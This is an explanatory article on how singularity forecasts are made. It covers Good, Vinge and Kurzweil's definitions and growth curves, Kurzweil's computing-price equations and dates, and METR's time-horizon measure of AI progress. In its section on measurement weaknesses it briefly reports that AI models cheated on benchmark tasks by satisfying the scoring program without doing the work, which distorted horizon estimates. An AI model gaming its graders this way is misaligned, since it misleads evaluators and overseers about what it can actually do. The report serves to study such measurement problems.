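# Trend extrapolation and models of intelligence in singularity forecasts

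## What singularity forecasts claim and how they are made

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which they discussed how ever faster progress seemed to be heading for some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book.

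Singularity forecasts often include a date. The philosopher David Chalmers collected several in *The Singularity* (2010). The statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, though Yudkowsky had disowned his more than a decade before 2021. The list is a poor way to judge the forecasters' accuracy, because the four men were not all predicting the same event and did not reason in the same way.

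### Three meanings of the word

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Chalmers restates this as an argument with two premises. The first is that there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second, which relies on the loop of machines designing better machines, is that if there is such AI, there will also be AI at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The conclusion is that there will be AI of this second kind. The argument doesn't specify a date or a pace. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion",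 in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish each round of design sooner. Either could happen without the other.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for a limit of foresight, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals. He thought the change required superhuman intelligence, though not necessarily in a separate machine, since close links between people and computers were among his four routes to it. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, rapid progress would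 only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gives the singularity a less absolute meaning: a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" in which technology only appears to advance at infinite speed. Growth rates stay finite, but the change looks like a break to unaided humans because they could not keep up. He also rejects at least the strong form of Vinge's limit, since he holds that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

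Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, though he found that most of the discussion falls into the same three groups. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions of these three support one another but the strong versions conflict. The modest versions are that change speeds up, that smarter minds would make the future different in kind, and that smarter minds could make themselves smarter. The conflict appears when someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines. That forecast contradicts both Vinge's claim that prediction fails once such machines arrive and Good's loop, which would push progress off the old curve.

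Evidence for one meaning of "singularity" may not support another. For example, a long, regular fall in the price of computing supports Kurzweil's picture of acceleration, but it doesn't show whether any machine will be able to design a better successor.

### Five shapes of growth

Arguments about singularities are often about which curve a quantity follows. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, so its doubling time never changes. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. Halfway across the board he had about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field, and by the last square he was owed 18 million trillion.

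In double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes each of these as a rule that gives a quantity's rate of change from its current size, A. The table shows five curves produced by such rules, all starting at 1 and initially growing by 10 per cent a year. The constants are arbitrary, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

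| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate of change* | *0.1* | *0.101 A (1 − A/100)* | *0.1 A* | *A (0.1 + 0.02 ln A)* | *0.1 A^1.2* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 36.5 | 54.6 | 458 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 5.9 | 58.8 | 134 | 4,115 | 312,500,000 |
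| 60 | 7.0 | 81.2 | 403 | about 109,000 | none (infinite at year 50) |

After ten years the logistic and exponential curves differ by less than 1 per cent, and so do the double-exponential and hyperbolic ones. A forecaster with a decade of data and measurement errors of a few per cent could not tell whether the series had a ceiling. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, has built much of his case on this confusion. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he holds that Kurzweil fits exponentials to many trends that follow S-curves.

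Ord doubts that anyone working on the models with infinity in the last column expects a real quantity to become infinite. Their proponents claim that a hyperbola may fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, and that factors outside the equation will change the growth before the date at which the equation reaches infinity. Exponential growth has limits too. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, so growth that depends on physical resources must eventually slow to about that rate. It is much less clear whether knowledge has a limit.

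### Extending a series and modelling its causes

Suppose a town council wants to know how many people will live in the town in thirty years. A clerk could use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past censuses and extending it, without any theory of why people have children or move house. Or the clerk could build a process model, which means estimating births, deaths and moves from what drives each, then calculating the population from them. In the simplest process model, the population's growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and if both stay constant the population follows an exponential curve. The two methods may then give the same forecast. The forecasts differ when something changes, such as a fall in the birth rate, because only the process model can take the change into account.

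The first method failed famously when it was applied to world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures in 1960. Their curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and the population on it doubles each time the time left before that date halves. It implied twice the 1960 population by about 1993, four times by 2010 and eight times by 2018. The first doubling came only slightly late, but in 2018 the population was still only about two and a half times that of 1960. Growth had stopped following the hyperbola in the 1970s, and the curve's good fit to two thousand years of data had given no indication that this would happen.

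Unlike von Foerster, the economist Michael Kremer modelled the causes of population growth, but his 1993 equations also reach infinity in a finite time. In Sandberg's account, Kremer assumed that more people produce more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that population rises to absorb whatever technology can feed, which holds income per head at subsistence. Together, these assumptions produce hyperbolic growth, because the population's growth rate is proportional to its size and doubles when the population doubles. The model may describe the distant past well, but it stops applying once people no longer turn extra output into extra children, and it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

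Even a model that includes the right causes can give very different forecasts depending on the values put into it. Rein Taagepera's population model, which Sandberg also reviews, adds natural resources and recycling. If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes effective in time, hyperbolic growth continues until it reaches some other limit. If the population grows large while resources remain, growth becomes double-exponential. The outcome depends on quantities that nobody knew accurately beforehand.

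An extrapolation needs a stable trend and a relevant measure. Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Chalmers objects to using hardware as the measure because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms. If he is right, even a perfectly reliable hardware trend could give the wrong date.

A process model needs correct causes and known parameters, and modellers can build their conclusion into the causes they choose. Sandberg found that economists tended to pick equations for the growth of knowledge that ruled out explosive growth, because they thought explosions looked unrealistic. Such a model cannot count as evidence that no explosion will happen. He defends modelling on the more modest grounds that writing down the equations forces people to show their assumptions and lets others see how changing one affects the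 outcome.

Good (1965) is among the forecasters who used a model of intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he argued that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons combine. His guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks prescient, but his date was wrong. A theory of how minds work is not enough to predict how long the engineering will take.

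### What "transformative" means, and the missing unit

Forecasters who call a future intelligence transformative are describing its effects on the world. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this purpose, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. It is less settled how large a change counts as transformative. Vinge had in mind a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), measures change by the economy's doubling time, which he estimates at 250,000 years before farming, 900 years after it, and fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another step of that kind might shorten it to a month or even a week. Chan and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues build on, use a narrower standard, AI progress so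 fast that years of advances happen within months. Laboratories could reach that pace well before the wider economy sped up as much as Hanson describes.

Researchers agree on units for economic output and population, but not for intelligence. Chalmers assumes a measure for the sake of his argument, and concedes that someone might deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence. Hutter illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment about a society of software minds. If everything in their world speeds up uniformly, the inhabitants notice no change, while the activity may come to look like random noise to outsiders, so it is hard to say who would observe the explosion. Some recent modellers avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently AI systems use computing power. Ord remarks that they are, strictly speaking, modelling an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence.

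Without a unit for intelligence, the shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale chosen, and growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises linearly on one scale, but observers see an exponential surge because they are poor at telling apart levels below the human one. The claim that intelligence "grows exponentially" therefore has little meaning until the forecaster names the measure. Hyperbolic growth to infinity depends less on the scale. Taking logarithms of the table's last column makes the numbers smaller, but they still go to infinity in year 50.

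### Three positions

*Making AI Inevitable* distinguishes critics who dispute only the rate or the curve from stronger sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term. Forecasters take one of three approaches. Some take a measure that has grown regularly and project it to the level they think matters. Others want to model intelligence first, because they think we can learn little from a curve until we know what intelligence is and what improves it. Still others treat people and machines together as the system that improves, and think it is a mistake to forecast machines alone.

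Kurzweil holds parts of two of these positions. He predicts when future events will happen by extrapolating the growth of computing power, and he expects people to become vastly smarter "as we merge with our technology". He describes our civilisation as already a human-machine one.

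## Kurzweil's case for extrapolating computing power

Kurzweil predicts the date of the singularity from the price of computing. He plots how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900, then extends the curve to estimate when that sum will buy as much computing as one human brain performs, and later as much as all human brains together. He expects the curve to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) expands his 2001 essay on the law to book length and puts the mathematics in an appendix.

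### Why progress should speed up

Kurzweil's argument in the 2001 essay starts from feedback. He says evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. DNA gave living things a digital record of which designs had worked. The body plans that appeared in the Cambrian period then let new versions of organs such as the brain evolve quickly. He sees technology as continuing this process, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones faster than they could with older tools.

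Investment strengthens the feedback, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year and correspondingly larger research budgets. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate should itself rise, which would turn exponential growth into double-exponential growth.

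Kurzweil agrees that every method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches a limit and follows an S-curve. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. In an interview for the website Edge, he gave the example of vacuum tubes. Manufacturers kept shrinking them until they could go no smaller and still hold a vacuum, and then transistors, which work quite differently, replaced them. By 2001 he counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only to the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

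Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology depends on two resources that don't run short in the same way. The first is the tools and knowledge from earlier stages, and the second is new ideas and changing market conditions. He accepts that matter and energy set a physical limit to computing, but he doesn't expect us to come near it this century. His argument is weaker on timing. Four past shifts between paradigms show that a new one can arrive before growth falters, but four cases are few, and nothing in the law explains why the next paradigm should arrive on time. A ten-year gap would make his predicted dates wrong even if growth then resumed.

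Kurzweil thinks computing is one example of a much older acceleration. In the 2005 book he takes milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plots the time from each to the next against how long ago it happened. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. He finds the same trend in fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, and argues that it therefore doesn't depend on his choice of events.

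Relying heavily on this graph would be a mistake. The first gap, from the origin of life to complex cells, was two billion years, roughly half of life's age. The gap between the personal computer and the Web was fourteen years, roughly half of the personal computer's age when the book came out. Events spaced this way get closer together without limit as they approach the date when someone draws the graph. People who compile such lists know recent history best and include more of it, which alone could produce a similar line in any century.

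### Forty-nine machines

The computing data are firmer, because each machine has a speed and a price. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and calculated how many instructions per second each performed per $1,000, in constant dollars. The results curved upwards when he plotted them on a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The industry took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding that much every day.

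Kurzweil chose speed per dollar because it captures every kind of improvement. Chip-makers were doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, and the shorter distances between transistors also let the circuits run twice as fast. Computing power therefore quadrupled every two years, or doubled every year. Better computer design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished, added to the gain.

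He fitted this curve to the points:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so one calculation per second would have cost $100 million. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula gives average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, close to the figures he reports. When extrapolated, it gives a doubling time of eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2049.

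### The equations

In the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil derives a curve of this shape from a few assumptions. He writes V for computing power per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. The quantities c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are constants. He begins with two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because separate inventions usually multiply one another's effects. The second makes the rate at which knowledge grows proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially:

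W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Computing power is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially too.

Next he adds N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumes that these also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the resources multiplied by the power of each machine:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

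The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises as spending rises. If N doubles, the doubling time halves. The solution is double-exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

W₀ is now a constant that sets the starting level. The 2001 essay makes a small error in its general formula, where the exponent grows only with the square of time. The formula therefore grows more slowly than a double exponential, although the curve fitted to the 49 machines is a double exponential.

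The appendix also considers stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W², which produces hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil rejects such equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches the data.

Kurzweil's equations don't match his fitted curve as well as he suggests. In the equations, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N. In the fitted curve, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so N would have to rise by the same factor, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Actual spending on computers rose vastly faster. According to the equations, a thousandfold rise after 1950 would have cut the doubling time from two years to less than a day. Extra money must therefore have bought far less extra progress than Kurzweil assumes. His model gives a reason for the curve to bend upwards, but he gets the size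 of the bend from the 49 machines, so his dates rely on trend extrapolation.

### From the curve to the dates

Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into dates. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16, his estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of every brain region. He rounded the human population to ten billion, which gives 10^26 calculations per second for all human brains together.

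S reaches 10^16 when 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) equals 27, around 2023. At that point $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain. One cent buys the same computing power around 2037, and $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains around 2049.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for dating the singularity to 2045, which uses both the price of computing and the total that the world spends on it. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars, about what he thought the world was already spending each year, would then buy 10^26, as much as all human brains combined. Once $1,000 buys 10^26, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much as all human brains. Kurzweil put the singularity a little before that point. As AI Impacts observes, the argument combines a hardware extrapolation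 with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

All these dates depend heavily on the doubling time. Suppose $1,000 bought a billion calculations per second at the start of 2000. One brain's worth is ten million times more, which takes about 23 doublings. This would take about 23 years if computing power doubles every year, and about 46 years if it doubles every two. The table shows the results for other rates.

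| Doubling time after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain (10^16) | $1,000 buys all human brains (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve (14 months, falling to 8) | 2023 | 2049 |
| 1 year | 2023 | 2056 |
| 16 months | 2031 | 2075 |
| 2 years | 2046 | 2112 |
| 3 years | 2069 | 2169 |

Kurzweil says that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move the dates by only a few years. This is true on his own curve, but it depends on his doubling time being right. The appendix gives 10^19 calculations per second as the requirement for simulating the details of every neuron and connection. That is a thousand times his main figure, and his curve reaches it less than nine years later. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so if each took two years, the delay would be twenty years.

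The 2001 dates also depend on the type of calculation counted. For 2000 and later, Kurzweil counted the calculations that neural networks perform, which he thought specialised circuits could do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He equated a factor of 100 with about six years of progress.

### Where human thinking comes in

In Kurzweil's equations, c₂ is the amount of new knowledge that comes from a given amount of computing. It also has to account for how clever engineers are and how hard their problems have become, because neither has its own variable. Kurzweil treats c₂ as constant, arguing that knowledge accumulates and that better computers make better design tools. But if each improvement were harder to find than the last, c₂ would fall, and growth could slow even while engineers had better computers. His argument is reasonable for chip design, but much less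 obviously so for working out how intelligence works.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, the text of a talk, he concedes that software has been improving more slowly than hardware. His 2005 timetable therefore dates the two separately, expecting personal computers to have enough hardware by about 2020 and researchers to have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He thought that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text.

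Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would scan it in detail, work out what each region does, and write programs that do the same. He pointed to the engineer Lloyd Watts, who had modelled much of the human auditory system as five parallel pathways and built software that could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil thought that by about 2030, nanobots (robots the size of blood cells) could scan the brain in finer detail from inside its capillaries.

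Kurzweil thinks this will be enough partly because the brain's design must fit into the human genome, which holds about a billion bytes. He estimates that removing repetition reduces the design to about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of a word-processing program at the time. A full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but he argues that much of this detail repeats within each region and that engineers need only the underlying methods. Once one machine has learned a skill, others can copy it in seconds, so he expects machines that match people to overtake them soon afterwards.

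The most important reason is that he expects knowledge of the brain to grow exponentially too. He says the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he compares the task to the Human Genome Project. In 1990, sceptics pointed out that biologists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, yet the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. If yearly output had doubled from that starting point, the work would have been only 1.3 per cent complete after seven years but would have finished in the fourteenth. But sequencing a genome is a matter of collecting data, so the example gives less reason to expect understanding of the brain to grow at the same pace.

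In 2001 Kurzweil also mentioned another route to the software. He predicted that during the 2010s computers would learn to read and understand documents, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. The large language models of the 2020s learned from enormous amounts of text, so they resemble this suggestion much more than the brain-scanning programme he emphasised most.

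### What he has kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in about 2045. He now describes the singularity mainly as an extension of human minds. He predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, which will provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological parts. He expects this to grow to many millions of times by 2045.

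In 2005 Kurzweil said that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year and that the doubling time was still shrinking. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months and described the long-run trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth with a roughly constant doubling time. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book appeared. His old formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the gain he reports.

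The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* compares the absolute levels and finds a larger gap. By Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 of computing in 2023 was two orders of magnitude short of the 10^16 he had forecast. By contrast, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a 2023 graphics card to his original graph and finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated", though it acknowledges other analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. The graph covers some twenty orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold shortfall is easy to miss by eye.

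If $1,000 bought 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 and that amount doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2032 and of all human brains around 2076. In 2045 it would buy about 10^19 calculations per second, whereas the 2005 formula gives more than 10^24. Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045, although the calculation that first supported it now gives a much later one. The slowdown weakens the 2029 prediction less, because that date always depended on software as well as hardware.

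He has continued to defend both dates. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). He plans to publish his next book that year, under a title that translates as "AGI Has Arrived!". In September 2026, the Hungarian news article *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu) described him as still predicting human-level AI by 2029 and a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. In his contribution to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that November, he gave no dates but said that machines are a way of "expanding who we are" and that this expansion will be exponential.

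## Extrapolating the performance of AI systems

Kurzweil's curve tracks the price of computing, so he had to guess separately when researchers would have the software for human-level AI. Many later forecasters avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can do and extrapolating the results. Better algorithms improve a system's performance just as faster chips do, so this approach partly answers Chalmers's objection that hardware is the wrong thing to measure. But these forecasters are still extrapolating a trend, and they still have to choose which tasks to measure.

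For a long time nobody had a suitable curve to extend. Researchers test AI on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, systems soon get nearly full marks on each new benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. High scores could also be misleading. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

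METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, compares them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. With this measure, GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, can be placed on the same chart as systems that write complex programs. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's law and reports that Wall Street investors study it as closely as AI researchers do.

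### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the original long tasks, writing code to match payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words, and experts needed an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

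For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. Each AI system then attempts every task six times with the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes doesn't count. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works alone for two hours.

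Next METR fits a curve to each system's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The curve is S-shaped, like the logistic growth curve, but it plots success against task length instead of growth over time.

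Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how shallow these curves can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, which imply a β of about 0.4. On that curve, the model would succeed on 89 per cent of tasks that take people eight minutes and 28 per cent of those that take 24 hours.

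A 50 per cent success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the leading models' time horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Between these two models, the horizon grew 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings, in 35 months, an average of one doubling every 4.7 months.

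### How fast the horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. With the larger task suite, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models released since 2024. The old suite gave 109 days for the same recent period, so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimate by 20 days.

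In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the correction cut the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and that METR's fit for models since 2023 then gave a doubling time of 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158). Most estimates of the doubling time later in 2026 were around four months.

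The newest measurement comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. They added much longer tasks to the suite. According to press reports summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

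These rates lead to noticeably different forecasts. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Getting from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)).

| Trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 23 months |
| Typical readings in mid-2026 | about 4 months | 14 months |
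| METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 12 months |
| METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

Counting from spring 2026, AI systems would reach tasks that take a working month in early 2027 at the fastest rate and in spring 2028 at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, or by about 2030. The November measurement fits the faster rates so far. At 3.6 months per doubling, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would grow to about 51 in the roughly half a year between it and GPT-6 Astra, not far above a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between and 16 hours was only a lower bound.

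Requiring higher reliability makes the forecast date later. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take another 5.4 doublings, which at four months per doubling is 22 months instead of 14.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes the same kind of projection with more statistical care. It leaves out models whose horizons exceed 16 hours, fits a line to the others, and repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the models to get a range of dates. The range accounts for which models METR happened to test, but not for the chance that different tasks would have produced a different line. The paper calls its dates extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

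### Where the measurements are weak

The chart is most uncertain at the top, the part that matters most to forecasters. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, which is slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it was then using.

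Measured human times for long tasks are also scarce. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. The extra tasks therefore help more with ranking the best models than with converting a model's rank into hours.

Cheating has made the top of the range even harder to interpret. A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

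In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026 and argued that little can be inferred about reliability from a 50 per cent success rate. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI. The results for Opus 4.5 support him on the level of performance, since its 99 per cent horizon would be about seven seconds if its fitted curve held that far. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate, as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have. A forecaster who needs reliable AI can therefore keep the slope of the trend but should expect AI systems to reach a given task length later.

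Other critics doubt the human completion times used in the measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR largely agrees that the tasks are unrealistic. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and almost none involves working with other people. The people METR times are also new to the problem, so an employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

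How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people find simple, and quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. He still thinks the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how closely the time a task takes people matches its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Across the suite, tasks that took people longer were clearly harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes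 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

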